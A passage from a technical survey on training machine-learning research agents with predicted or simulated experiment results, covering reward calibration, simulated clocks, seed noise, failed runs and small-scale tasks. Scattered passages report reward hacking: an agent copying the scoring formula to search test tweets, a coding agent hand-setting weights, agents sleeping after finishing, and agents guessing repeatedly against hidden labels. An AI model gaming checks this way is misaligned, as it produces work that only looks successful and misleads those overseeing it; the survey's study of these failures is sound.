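| Cosine similarity of advantages | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Wrongly reinforced proposals | 18% | 55% | 30–36% (at steps 16, 64 and 128) |

With fixed records, training from step 96 onward reinforced proposals that were worse than their group's average. By then the predictor also overestimated rewards by about 2 units on a scale from −6 to 6. With updated records, the overestimate stayed below 1 unit and fell to 0.17 after the fourth calibration.

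The two agents made different proposals, so this comparison alone can't show that the records caused the difference in results. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the same LM2LM proposals with both sets of records. At step 96, pairwise accuracy was 0.46 with the original records and 0.61 with the updated ones. That is strong evidence for calibration, but the predictor still put about four pairs in ten in the wrong order. The agent improved anyway, probably because errors that don't all favour the same kind of proposal tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

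### One overrated change

The clearest example is a particular change to the number of tokens a NanoChat model processes before each optimizer update. The original records had no experiment with this change. GPT-6-sol gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but the change's real reward on held-out tasks was about −1.46. At the start, roughly 30% of the agent's NanoChat proposals included it.

With fixed records, that share grew to 79% by step 64. Suppose the change has a predicted reward of 1, and every other proposal has a predicted and real reward of 0.2. As the share grows from 30% to 79%, the average predicted reward rises from 0.44 to 0.83, but the real average falls from −0.30 to −1.11. A trainer who watched only the predictions would think the agent was improving.

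With calibration, the first set of real runs included seven proposals with this change, and five did worse than the reference recipe. GPT-6-sol then lowered the reward for the change to −1.66. The agent took time to respond, so the share of proposals with it still rose to 45% at step 24 before falling to 8% by step 64. At the end, the calibrated agent averaged −1.89 on NanoChat, while the agent trained without calibration averaged −10.84. Calibration prevented a serious mistake, but the agent did not find a recipe better than the reference.

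The predictor got another NanoChat question right from its records. It gave an optimizer based on orthogonalized momentum high rewards for OLMo-3 and Qwen3 models and strongly negative rewards for NanoChat. The agent learned to use this optimizer in 78% of its OLMo-3 proposals and none of its NanoChat proposals, and the live runs supported both choices. So the agent learned that a good change for one model family can be bad for another, but its heavy reliance on one optimizer suggests that it also learned, in part, a short list of changes to favour.

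### Which proposals to run

LM2LM runs the proposals with the highest predicted rewards, spread across tasks, because training is about to reinforce them. In the search by Ko and colleagues, the predictor's confidence also affects what runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors at the top of the ranking also matter most in chatbot training, where over-optimization comes mainly from failing to tell excellent answers from very good ones.

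Lin and colleagues compared three ways to spend 200 real runs.

| The 100 runs added to the initial records | Average gain, autoregressive models |
|---|---|
| The agent's top-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| Random records, all added before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals by the agent | 10.84 |

Testing the agent's own proposals isn't enough, since testing a random sample of them did worse than adding random records at the start. In NanoChat, the first random sample missed the harmful change, and GPT-6-sol kept rewarding it until the second sample, after step 40. The agent responded slowly, and the change still rose to 80% of its proposals at step 48.

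A random sample also produced a misleading success. One OLMo-3 proposal replaced local attention, the part of the network that relates nearby words, with another operation. The change happened to improve its own training task by 1.43%, and GPT-6-sol began to reward it on other tasks. By the end, it appeared in 53% of the agent's proposals on held-out OLMo-3 tasks, where it lowered performance on average. The average gain on those tasks was −6.37, compared with 7.39 for the agent calibrated on top-rated proposals.

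OLMo-3 supplies 29 of the 60 starting points, so this difference lowers the overall average by (7.39 + 6.37) × 29/60 = 6.65, which is more than the entire 6.22 gap between the two methods. The advantage of top-rated proposals in this test may therefore be due in large part to one unlucky record, and Lin and colleagues report no repeat with another random sample. Running top-rated proposals is still sensible because it finds harmful overestimates early. But a top-rated proposal can succeed on one task and fail on others, so it would be useful to test a surprising success on a second task.

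### What LM2LM leaves open

LM2LM trains an agent only to decide what to try next. The agent doesn't write the code, fix crashes or complete a project, and Lin and colleagues name longer research campaigns as future work. Its proposals stay within a defined set of changes and ranges. The held-out autoregressive models have 153 to 486 million parameters, and nobody has tested whether the preferred changes also help much larger models.

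Another limitation is that the predictor, GPT-6-sol, is itself a strong research model. The smaller agent may mainly be learning from GPT-6-sol's own predictions, corrected by 200 experiments. The agent's better proposals don't rule this out, since judging a proposal can be easier than coming up with one.

A simpler alternative, without reinforcement learning, would be to let the untrained agent write many proposals and have GPT-6-sol use the same 200 records to choose the best. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest how well it might work. When Qwen3.8-27B had 300 records in its prompt, the best of its four proposals had an average gain of 16.54 on autoregressive models, close to the trained agent's average of 17.06. GPT-6-sol wouldn't always find the best of four, but at a few cents per prediction it could choose from a hundred.

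### A predictor no stronger than the agent

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on results predicted by an untrained copy of the agent's own model instead of a stronger model. The tasks are Kaggle competitions, and the score is the percentage of human entries that a solution beats. In the table, "mixed" training runs real experiments for about 10% of the groups.

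| Source of the rewards | 4-billion-parameter agent | GPU-hours | 9-billion-parameter agent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | – | 9.6 | – |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Mixed, uncorrected | 13.5 | – | 16.8 | – |
| Mixed, corrected | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |

Training on predictions alone gave both agents about 71% of the improvement they got from real runs, using less than a third of the compute. An agent can therefore learn much from a predictor that has no more information than the agent does. Corrected predictions did better than real runs, which is harder to explain. The difference may be chance, since the test has only 14 tasks.

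The correction has two parts. The first uses the real runs to learn how predicted scores relate to real ones, then adjusts all predictions to match. For example, if solutions with a predicted score of 0.8 have an average real score of 0.5, a prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.5. The second part gives each group with real scores more weight when recent predictions have been poor, up to four times the weight of any other group. At that maximum, the groups with real scores supply about 31% of the total weight.

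Yang and colleagues prove that an uncorrected bias limits how good the agent can become, however long it trains. With their correction, the limit disappears over time, but the proof assumes that, apart from random noise, better solutions get higher predictions. The correction can bring two scores closer together or make them equal, but it can't reverse their order. It therefore couldn't have fixed the NanoChat error, where the predictor scored a harmful change above harmless ones. Adding a new record to the predictor's prompt can reverse the order, as it did in LM2LM.

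### Agents for other tasks

Agents that shop online or use websites have a milder form of the same problem, because practicing on real websites is slow and the sites are hard to reset. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which replaces the website with a language model that predicts the next page and determines whether the agent has succeeded. DreamGym also generates new tasks that the agent solves about half the time. The table gives success rates averaged over three agent models, all trained with the same reinforcement learning method.

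| Training | Online shop | Household tasks in text | Realistic websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Simulation only | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Simulation, then 5,000 real steps | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Training only in simulation worked nearly as well as real training in the shop but fell short on household tasks. Its success on the realistic websites is partly due to a weak comparison, because Chen and colleagues could run only four copies of the real sites at once and the automatic grading made mistakes. The "simulation only" results also depended on real data, since the simulator was trained on 3,600 to 5,200 recorded attempts in each environment.

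Later work has also reported better results from simulated training than from real training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) attributes its result to simulated difficulties that rarely occur in real environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, warns of the same drift that Lin and colleagues measured, in which a simulator's responses become less realistic as agents reach situations it never learned about.

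The next page of an online shop is probably much easier to predict than the effect of a new optimizer, so these success rates are weak evidence about research agents. The most useful result for research agents may be the one in the last row of the table, where a short period of real practice after simulation gave better results than 80,000 real steps alone in all three environments. LM2LM never uses a measured gain as a reward, and Lin and colleagues didn't test whether finishing the training with live runs would help.

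## Simulating time, noise and failed runs

The predictor in LM2LM returns a single number for every proposal within seconds. A live run might take two hours or nine, would score slightly differently with another random seed, and might crash before it produces a score. An agent that practises only on instant, noise-free results has no reason to learn how to divide limited hours among experiments, stop a run that is going badly, repeat a run to check a surprising result, or recover from a crash. A builder can simulate much of the delay, noise and failure of live runs from the durations, learning curves and error messages they produce, which take almost no extra compute to store.

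### A clock that runs on recorded durations

The simplest fix is to store each run's duration and add it to a simulated clock when the agent requests that run. If the agent has 24 hours and requests a run that originally took 5 hours, it has 19 hours left, although the lookup took milliseconds.

Results from parallel runs also need to arrive in the order the runs would finish. Suppose an agent has four GPUs and starts runs A (5 hours), B (2 hours), C (9 hours) and D (3 hours) together. A plain lookup returns all four results at once. On real hardware, B finishes first, and the agent has to choose its next experiment knowing only B's result. In this example, it starts two more runs, E and F.

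| Hour | Result that arrives | Results known | Run started on the free GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | 1 | E (4 hours) |
| 3 | D | 2 | F (1 hour) |
| 4 | F | 3 | – |
| 5 | A | 4 | – |
| 6 | E | 5 | – |
| 9 | C | 6 | – |

F's result arrives before those of A and C, which started three hours earlier. The six runs use 24 GPU-hours but only 9 hours pass, so the simulator has to count compute and elapsed time separately.

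Researchers who test search methods on result tables used to get results in the right order by making each worker sleep for the recorded duration of its run, which could take days. *Python Wrapper for Simulating Multi-Fidelity Optimization on HPO Benchmarks without Any Wait* (Watanabe, 2023) replaced the sleeping with one clock per worker. Each clock adds up the durations of that worker's runs, and the program releases a result only when its worker's clock shows the earliest time. In the example, runs A, B, C and D put the four clocks at 5, 2, 9 and 3, so the program releases B's result first. The same worker then starts run E, which moves its clock to 6, so D's result is next. In two tests with four workers, 450 evaluations took 15 and 23 seconds instead of hours to days.

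*Fast Benchmarking of Asynchronous Multi-Fidelity Optimization on Zero-Cost Benchmarks* (Watanabe, Mallik and colleagues, 2024) also counts the time a search method spends choosing its next experiment, which matters when a language model reasons for several minutes. Its experiments ran about 1,300 times faster than they would have with sleeping workers, which would have needed about 1,800 CPU-years. On a test function, the speedup was 6,700 times with separate processes and 130,000 times with a single process, but the single process couldn't reproduce the results when noise was added.

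The number of workers also changed which search methods did well. One method, DEHB, was in the top group with one worker and in the bottom group with eight. An agent that practises by running one experiment at a time may therefore learn strategies that work poorly on a cluster.

If a table lacks some durations, a surrogate model can estimate them. Zela and colleagues predicted training times in the DARTS space with an R² of 0.987, although every network there used the same training recipe. Once the table has durations, its builder can also report performance against compute used, as Lindauer and Hutter advise, without further runs.

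### Making time count

A clock can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent sees it and the reward depends on it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. The paper also asked agents how long a finished run had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with the session available and 5.38 with timestamps and other time cues removed. Agents evidently judge time from the text they see, so a simulator should write simulated times into its logs and clock readings. Otherwise the agent will read that nine hours of training took a fraction of a second, and may notice that nothing ran.

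Many quick attempts work best when results are instant, and careful choices work best when experiments are slow. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added artificial delays to text adventure games. In one game without delays, a model with 8 billion parameters beat models with 14 and 32 billion under a short time limit, because it could try more actions. With delays of about 50 seconds per action, the largest model did best in all four games.

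Ma and colleagues trained a model to manage its time by giving late answers no reward and giving correct answers a bonus for using more of the available time. That bonus could also teach an agent to wait. In 14 of 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. Extra time often has little value, since asking for more, typically 16 times as much, raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks.

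Charging for time seems safer. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, use the reward

r − ρ × δ

where r is the score, δ is the run's duration and ρ is an estimate of the reward a good policy earns per unit of time. If ρ is 0.02 per hour, a gain of 0.10 in two hours is worth 0.06, and a gain of 0.15 in nine hours is worth −0.03. On Kaggle tasks with equal time budgets, this did 19.2% better on average than training that ignored time, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. Tian and Yang used live runs, but the formula needs only a score and a duration, and a table can supply both.

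But the simulated clock shouldn't determine when rollouts reach the trainer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang and colleagues describe live training that updates the policy as results arrive. If the policy proposes one-minute and one-hour programs equally often, a worker running only the short ones returns 60 results in the time another takes to return a single result from a one-hour program. On one task, their agent settled on a simple model that trained in under a second, although slower programs scored better. They corrected this by multiplying each update by the program's duration. With stored results, every lookup is instant, so the trainer can wait for the whole group.

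### Practising when to stop

To let an agent practise early stopping, the builder stores each run's learning curve and reveals it only up to the current simulated time. The agent then chooses whether to continue or stop the run. If it stops the nine-hour run C after two hours, it gets seven GPU-hours back.

Agents already stop runs early in live searches. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language model compares each run with the best finished one every 15 minutes. It stopped 62.1% of runs, which saved an estimated 40–60% of GPU use. These figures don't show how many of the stopped runs would have ended up best. With a table of complete learning curves, a trainer can check this and penalise an agent for stopping such a run.

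Even a single decision could save a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol look at sets of pretraining runs after 20% of the budget and choose one run from each set to continue. The chosen runs came very close to the best final loss and needed 34–43% less compute than a rule that keeps the current leaders. They propose a fuller environment, built on a database of past runs, in which an agent can launch, stop, continue or modify a run.

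Modifying a run is the hardest of these actions to simulate. If the agent lowers the learning rate at hour 2, the stored curve no longer applies, and the rest of the curve has to come from a predictor or a live run. Extending a run can cause the same problem. When a search method extends a run from 20 epochs to 100, Watanabe and colleagues' simulator counts only the extra 80 epochs. This is realistic only if the learning rate follows the same schedule in both cases.

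A training curve also depends on the random seed. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, the best seed of the largest model needed 1 million steps to reach the quality that the worst seed reached after 2 million. An agent that practises on one curve per configuration may learn to trust early differences that another seed would reverse.

### What happens when an agent repeats a run

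In this invented example, a configuration has a true accuracy of 80.0%, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The builder has stored three runs, which scored 80.3, 79.9 and 80.1. A surrogate predicts 79.8 with a spread of 0.06.

| Source of the result | Answers to four identical requests | Average after many requests |
|---|---|---|
| One stored seed | 80.3, 80.3, 80.3, 80.3 | 80.3 |
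| Random choice among three seeds | 79.9, 80.3, 80.3, 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Random draw from the surrogate's spread | 79.8, 79.9, 79.8, 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Live runs | 80.3, 79.9, 80.1, 79.8 | 80.0 |

With one stored seed, repeats reveal nothing, so the agent learns not to make them and a lucky entry keeps its advantage.

Sampling among seeds makes the first few repeats informative, but three stored runs provide only three measurements. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.2, an agent that made ten requests would calculate a standard error of 0.2/√10 = 0.06, while the stored average has a standard error of 0.2/√3 = 0.12. It is better to return each seed's result once and then report that there are no more.

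A surrogate can supply unlimited random draws, but averaging more of them only brings the result closer to the surrogate's own prediction, including its error. The spread of the draws may also be too narrow. Zela and colleagues fitted ten models of each type and used the variation among their predictions as the noise. The average spread was 0.06 points for the graph network and 0.03 for the two tree methods. Their repeated live runs imply a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, if the noise is normally distributed. The spread can be too small because each model smooths out the noise, so the models can make similar predictions even when the real result varies a lot. An agent trained on such draws would take small differences too seriously, so the builder should measure the noise with repeated live runs and add it to the prediction.

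In live research, repeated runs matter more as improvements get smaller. The agent in *Large Discovery Models* (2026) began to repeat runs once its gains fell to the level of the noise, about 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures the seed noise of each problem and accepts a gain only after checking it with new seeds.

*AutoScientists* (2026) has a more detailed rule. It immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations of single-run noise, but a smaller gain needs a second run that also beats the current best program. If a new program is only as good as the current one, which has a single recorded score, this rule still replaces the current program about a third of the time, compared with half the time if any higher score were accepted. This happens because both new runs are compared with the same recorded score, which may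 be unluckily low. Rerunning the current program as well would help. An agent could discover such a strategy in training, but only if repeats return new measurements and add their full duration to the clock.

### Keeping the failures

A surrogate trained without failed runs can miss memory limits as well as disastrous learning rates. Suppose larger batches improve the loss, but the GPU runs out of memory above a batch size of 128. If the builder deletes the failed runs, the surrogate will probably predict that 256 is better still, and the agent will learn to propose it. The table should record each failure with its error message and the time until the crash. It should also give the peak memory use of successful runs, because a batch that is too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU may fit on an 80-gigabyte one.

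If a run diverges, meaning that its loss shoots up and never recovers, the simulator should also return the loss curve, so that the agent can learn to recognise the problem early. If a configuration is invalid, the simulator should return the error that the real program would print. Replacing the configuration with a similar valid entry, as Guo and colleagues did, removes the agent's chance to practise fixing it.

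Failures are too common to treat as exceptions. In Ko and colleagues' collection, 42% of the programs were attempts to fix an earlier one. Only 8% of the crashes were syntax errors, which are visible in the code.

When the reward includes a penalty for elapsed time, a quick failure can score higher than a useful long run. In the example with ρ = 0.02, a program that crashes in its first second earns about 0, while a useful nine-hour run earns −0.03. Tian and Yang prevent this by counting the full time limit plus a penalty of 10 for every failure. A builder who wants a realistic clock can advance it by the failed run's true duration and apply the penalty only to the reward.

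If every rollout in a group fails, equal penalties give the agent nothing to learn from. Yang and colleagues start the reward at −10 and add 0.1 for each stage a program completes, such as loading the data or building the model. Four failures that completed 1, 1, 3 and 4 stages then have advantages of −0.125, −0.125, +0.075 and +0.175. A separate copy of the model inserts the print statements that mark these stages, so the agent can't earn credit by printing the messages itself. Stored logs can also show which stages a program completed.

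Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the proposal. Workers never die in Watanabe and colleagues' simulator, but the builder can add random interruptions. With a 2% chance of interruption per hour, a nine-hour run has a 17% chance (1 − 0.98⁹) of being interrupted, which gives an agent a reason to save its progress.

Timeouts are harder to simulate for programs that nobody has run, and MLE-World predicted them worse than any other outcome. Suppose a program trains five models for 20 epochs each on 50,000 images, or 5 million images in total. This takes 1.4 hours at 1,000 images per second and 4.6 hours at 300, so under a three-hour limit the program finishes only at the faster speed. The speed depends on the GPU, the disk and the image-loading code, so the program text alone may not be enough to predict a timeout. Actually running the first hundred steps would give a much better estimate.

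### The builder's choices in order

Recording the details of each run, such as its duration and any error message, comes first because missing details can be recovered only by running the experiment again. The builder can add most other features later in software. A few live runs with the trained agent should reveal what the simulation is missing.

| Choice | Symptom if the builder leaves it out |
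|---|---|
| 1. Record durations, curves, memory use and errors for every run | The simulator has to invent them, and the agent's time estimates are wrong on real hardware |
| 2. Keep invalid, out-of-memory and diverged runs | The agent proposes configurations that crash, then repeats them or gives up |
| 3. Store several seeds, or measure the noise | The agent never repeats a run and reports gains that disappear with a new seed |
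| 4. Charge durations to a clock and release parallel results in order | The agent exceeds its time limit, or leaves GPUs idle until every run has finished |
| 5. Show simulated times and the remaining budget | The agent starts a nine-hour run with two hours left |
| 6. Reveal learning curves gradually | The agent lets hopeless runs finish |
| 7. Make the reward depend on time, with a separate penalty for failure | The agent chooses slow experiments for tiny gains, or submits programs that crash at once |

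## Running smaller experiments for real

Real runs have their own timing, noise and crashes, so these don't have to be simulated. If each run is short enough, an agent can train on measured results throughout. But the agent then practises on experiments that differ from the ones it will later have to do.

### Tasks with a hundred examples

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that experiments on Kaggle tasks are slow mainly because the datasets are large. Their system, SandMLE, uses language models to invent new tasks with 50 to 200 examples each. Shrinking the existing datasets would have been simpler, but it would have changed the test sets, so the human leaderboards would no longer have applied.

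SandMLE starts from 60 tasks in MLE-bench. A language model plays four roles in turn to create each new task:

- The *data strategist* reduces the original task to its structure, moves it to a new field and adds a difficulty such as blurred images. It also invents a hidden rule of the form label = f(features) + noise.
- The *developer* writes a program that creates the data, applies the rule and trains several baseline models. Their scores become the thresholds for beating the median and for bronze, silver and gold medals.
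- The *operations engineer* writes the script that scores a submission against the hidden labels.
- The *technical writer* describes the task without revealing the answers.

SandMLE turned one task with 196,157 photographs of wild animals into a task about road damage with 147 artificial images. A program draws a road surface, adds cracks or potholes, and blurs the picture as if it were taken from a moving car. The label depends on measurable properties of the image, such as its contrast and the share of pixels that lie on an edge.

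Zhou and colleagues began with 1,200 drafts. For 1,119 of them, the developer produced a working data program within five attempts, and 1,106 of those also got a working scoring script. A final check, which required the thresholds to be in the right order and the gold threshold to be better than random predictions, removed 194 tasks. That left 848 for training and 64 for validation. The check doesn't compare the lower thresholds with random predictions, so in some tasks an agent might beat the median threshold by guessing.

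The tasks separate strong models from weak ones. On 64 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 92.9% of its comparisons with three other models, and GPT-4o-mini won 25.5%.

### Faster steps and partial rewards

The average program took 196.17 seconds on the original tasks and 14.31 seconds on the small ones, which is 13.7 times faster. Training consisted of 100 updates. If each update used 16 tasks with four rollouts per task, and every rollout ran the maximum of 20 programs, training would require 128,000 executions. These would take about 510 GPU-hours on the small tasks and 7,000 on the originals.

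The reward is the sum of points for separate achievements. An agent earns up to 0.1 for putting its reasoning in the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 each for reaching bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. The following invented group shows how this differs from a reward of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold.

| Rollout | Reward by milestones | Advantage | Reward for gold only | Advantage |
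|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid submission | 0.1 | −0.375 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Valid, below the median | 0.4 | −0.075 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Above the median | 0.5 | +0.025 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Silver | 0.9 | +0.425 | 0.1 | 0 |

If only gold earns a reward, the agent learns nothing from this group, even though one rollout was far better than the others. Zhou and colleagues tested both rewards on Qwen3 models of three sizes. With the gold-only reward, the largest model won medals on 3 of the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite, the easiest part of the benchmark. With the milestone reward, it won medals on 6.

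### What the agents gained

The main comparison is with models trained to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original tasks. The table shows the number of test tasks with a medal, calculated from the published percentages.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Imitation | SandMLE | Gain over imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 | 66.9% |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 24.7% |
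| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 20.3% |

The relative gains of 20.3% to 66.9% therefore come from one or two extra medals per model, and any one of these gains could be luck. The trained models never won fewer medals than the untrained ones, including in tests with two other agent programs, AIDE and AIRA, which is more convincing. Still, all these tests use the same 22 tasks, and the 30-billion-parameter model gained nothing under AIDE.

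Results on MLE-Dojo, a larger benchmark with 62 tasks, suggest that much of the improvement is in reliability. With AIDE, the 30-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 25.99 to 28.72, and its share of valid submissions rose from 59.7% to 77.4%. If those averages count failures as zero, the average score of a valid submission fell from about 44 to 37 with AIDE, but rose from about 41 to 46 with another agent program. So the training clearly taught the model to finish more tasks, but the evidence that it finds better solutions is mixed.

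A builder can also keep the tasks realistic by giving up reinforcement learning. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) generated 555 tasks around real datasets and ran GPT-5 on each up to 256 times, with one GPU per rollout. They then trained smaller models to imitate the better attempts, which raised average scores on MLGym by 6–9%. GPT-5 never improved on the baseline in 195 of the tasks, so those gave the smaller models little worth imitating, whereas reinforcement learning could still discover a solution.

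### One live step at a time

ML-Agent, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the real datasets and shortens the rollout. GPT-4o-mini first produced 10,000 recorded attempts at nine tasks, each with at most 15 steps and 30 minutes of running time. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model takes a single action from a point in one of these recordings and the system runs that action for real, so the model can practise the tenth step of a project without running the first nine again.

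An error earns −1, and an action that doesn't edit the code, such as reading a file, earns 0. A successful edit earns

(new score − previous score) / (best human score − starting score)

Suppose the starting script scores 0.60, the best human score is 0.90, and an edit raises the current score from 0.70 to 0.73. The reward is 0.03/0.30 = 0.1. One crash therefore cancels the reward from ten such improvements, which pushes the agent towards safe edits. An edit that lowers the score now but makes a bigger improvement possible later gets a negative reward.

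Training used eight A100 GPUs. On ten new tasks, the agent improved the starting script by 15.91% on average. An agent trained on whole rollouts, from the same starting model and with the same number of updates, improved it by only 2.86% and took much more GPU time to train. Two tasks account for 79% of the first agent's total gain, and its improvement on the other eight averages about 4%.

Reinforcement learning on more tasks gave larger gains on new ones, roughly 3% with three training tasks, 6% with six and 16% with nine. But the agent always started from another model's recordings, so it got no practice recovering from its own earlier mistakes.

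### Correcting for fast programs

Live training that updates the policy as results arrive favours fast programs, as Yang and colleagues found. In a period of length T, the trainer receives about

π × T / Δt

results from a type of program, where π is the probability that the policy proposes it and Δt is its running time. Their correction, multiplying each update by Δt, cancels the division. They also divide by the batch's average running time to avoid very large updates.

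They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 Kaggle tasks. Each task took eight A100s one to three days, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. The correction led the agent to try slower but better methods, such as gradient boosting in place of a simple linear model. Average running times still tended to fall during training. One likely reason is that slow programs more often reach the time limit, which leaves no score to reweight.

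The trained model did better than much larger prompted models on 8 of the 12 tasks, and it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. The comparison favours the trained model because its reward was the test score itself and the reported result is the best of 128 final programs, whereas AIDE has to choose its program by a validation score. Yang and colleagues also trained a new agent for every task, so the results don't show whether any of the skill transfers to other tasks.

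Real execution didn't prevent shortcuts either. In one task, the agent had to find the phrase that expresses a tweet's sentiment. When it received no partial credit for intermediate steps, it copied the scoring formula into its program and searched each test tweet for the best-scoring phrase, without using machine learning.

### An hour on a seventh of a GPU

Choosing how to shrink an experiment can be part of the task. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) created 242 training tasks and 68 test tasks by removing one results figure at a time from 100 published papers. The agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that can delegate the coding to GPT-5.5. It has 60 minutes on one-seventh of an H200 GPU to reproduce the missing figure. If the original experiment was too large for that, Faraday must design a faithful smaller version.

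Each update used 80 rollouts, so the experiments took at most 80/7 = 11.4 GPU-hours per update. Training lasted at least 461 updates, and the experiments for 461 updates took at most about 5,300 GPU-hours. These figures exclude running the language models and grading the results. If every rollout had used eight GPUs for eight hours, 461 updates would have taken 2.4 million GPU-hours.

A scaled-down experiment has no single correct result, so a second coding agent grades the work. It inspects the code and the original figure and scores several things, including whether the experiment tests the paper's claim. Faraday's reward is the average of three gradings.

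Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks, and its average score was 6% higher than Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. But the same kind of judge supplied both the training reward and the test score, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. The judge and the experts put about 60% of pairs in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.19), while two human experts agreed on about 65%. Both figures would probably be higher on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two automatic judges disagreed. In 41 cases where the judge had rated Faraday's rollout far above the competition, people preferred Faraday's work in 29.

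Faraday sometimes behaved as one would want a researcher to. In one task, a small recurrent network failed to train, and the coding agent began setting the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped the agent and found a training recipe that worked.

Falck and colleagues also tried eight replications at full scale, with up to eight hours and eight B300 GPUs. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 on five of them. Each agent had one attempt per task, and if a coin toss had decided each task, Faraday would have won five or more 36% of the time. It is therefore still unclear whether practice on small experiments prepares an agent for large ones.

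### What a short pilot adds

Foster and colleagues' judge, which chooses among 15 candidate programs, can first run simplified versions of them, called pilots, for about five minutes. The agent had 24 hours on one H200 per task with or without pilots, and time spent on pilots counted toward that limit.

| How the agent chooses | Average score on 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Prediction alone | 0.711 |
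| Prediction after pilots | 0.729 |
| Best validation score after running all 15 | 0.748 |

Pilots raised the share of the available improvement achieved from about 40% to 70%. However, it is uncertain whether pilots work better than prediction. A guided run beat an unguided one 59% of the time with either method, and Foster and colleagues report no direct test between the two.

The evidence is much clearer on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches. GPT-5 picked the better program in 64.7% of pairs by prediction alone, 78.5% after five minutes of pilot experiments, 82.8% after 30 minutes, and 84.0% after four hours. Most of the improvement came in the first five minutes. The researchers told the agent it had 45 minutes, because an agent that knew the true limit tended to stop too early.

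A pilot adds evidence, unlike a predicted log, because its result depends on the actual data, software and hardware. Suppose that, based on the code and task description, program 1 has a 60% chance of being better, and that the better program wins the pilot 75% of the time.

| Pilot's result | Probability | Chance that the pilot's winner is better |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 wins | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.45/0.55 = 82% |
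| Program 2 wins | 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.30/0.45 = 67% |

Choosing the program that the pilot favours is correct 45% + 30% = 75% of the time, while reasoning about the code alone is correct at most 60% of the time. If program 1 had started with an 80% chance, the judge should choose it even after a pilot that favours program 2, so running the pilot would have been a waste of time. Pilots are most useful when the judge is unsure which program is better.

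### What shrinking distorts

A small run measures real performance at small scale, but the better recipe there may not be the better one in a longer run. Suppose the loss after t hours is 2.9 + 0.4/t for recipe P and 2.7 + 0.8/t for recipe Q. After one hour, P has the lower loss, at 3.3 compared with 3.5 for Q. After eight hours, Q has the lower loss, at 2.80 compared with 2.95 for P. The curves cross at two hours, so any shorter test picks the wrong recipe for an eight-hour run. Repeating the short test with more seeds doesn't correct this error and makes the wrong choice look more certain.

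The best learning rate in Li and colleagues' formula rises with the amount of data, so a 215-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens would probably do better at 0.0015 than at 0.0049, and the order would probably reverse at 100 billion tokens. Agents that learn from stored small-scale results face the same problem, because the best settings in those results may not be the best for larger runs.

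Foster and colleagues' pilots give a rough idea of how often rankings change. The judge still chose wrongly in 21.5% of pairs after five minutes of pilots and in 16% after four hours. Not all of these errors come from shrinking the experiments, because a program counted as better if it or any later version of it reached the higher score.

How a pilot saves time also matters. Pilots on the full dataset were more reliable than those on a sample of it. Training for fewer epochs or leaving out ensembles, which combine several models, did no harm. Accuracy dropped sharply when the pilot removed the learning-rate schedule or the data augmentation (random changes to the training examples), probably because the candidates' success depended on them. A pilot should therefore keep the parts in which the candidates differ.

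With very small datasets, an agent can also be rewarded for luck. With 50 test examples and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If an agent submits ten equally good programs with independent errors, the highest score will be, on average, about 11 points above the true accuracy. With 5,000 test examples, the difference would be about 1 point. SandMLE's instructions tell the agent to grade each submission with a scoring tool and keep refining it. If that tool uses the hidden labels, the agent can earn some of its reward by guessing repeatedly.

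Training on a small dataset can also lead an agent to prefer the wrong methods. A simple classifier using a few hand-made measurements may beat a large neural network on 147 images, especially when a formula generated the labels, but the network should win easily on 196,157 real photographs. Zhou and colleagues don't report which methods their agents came to prefer.

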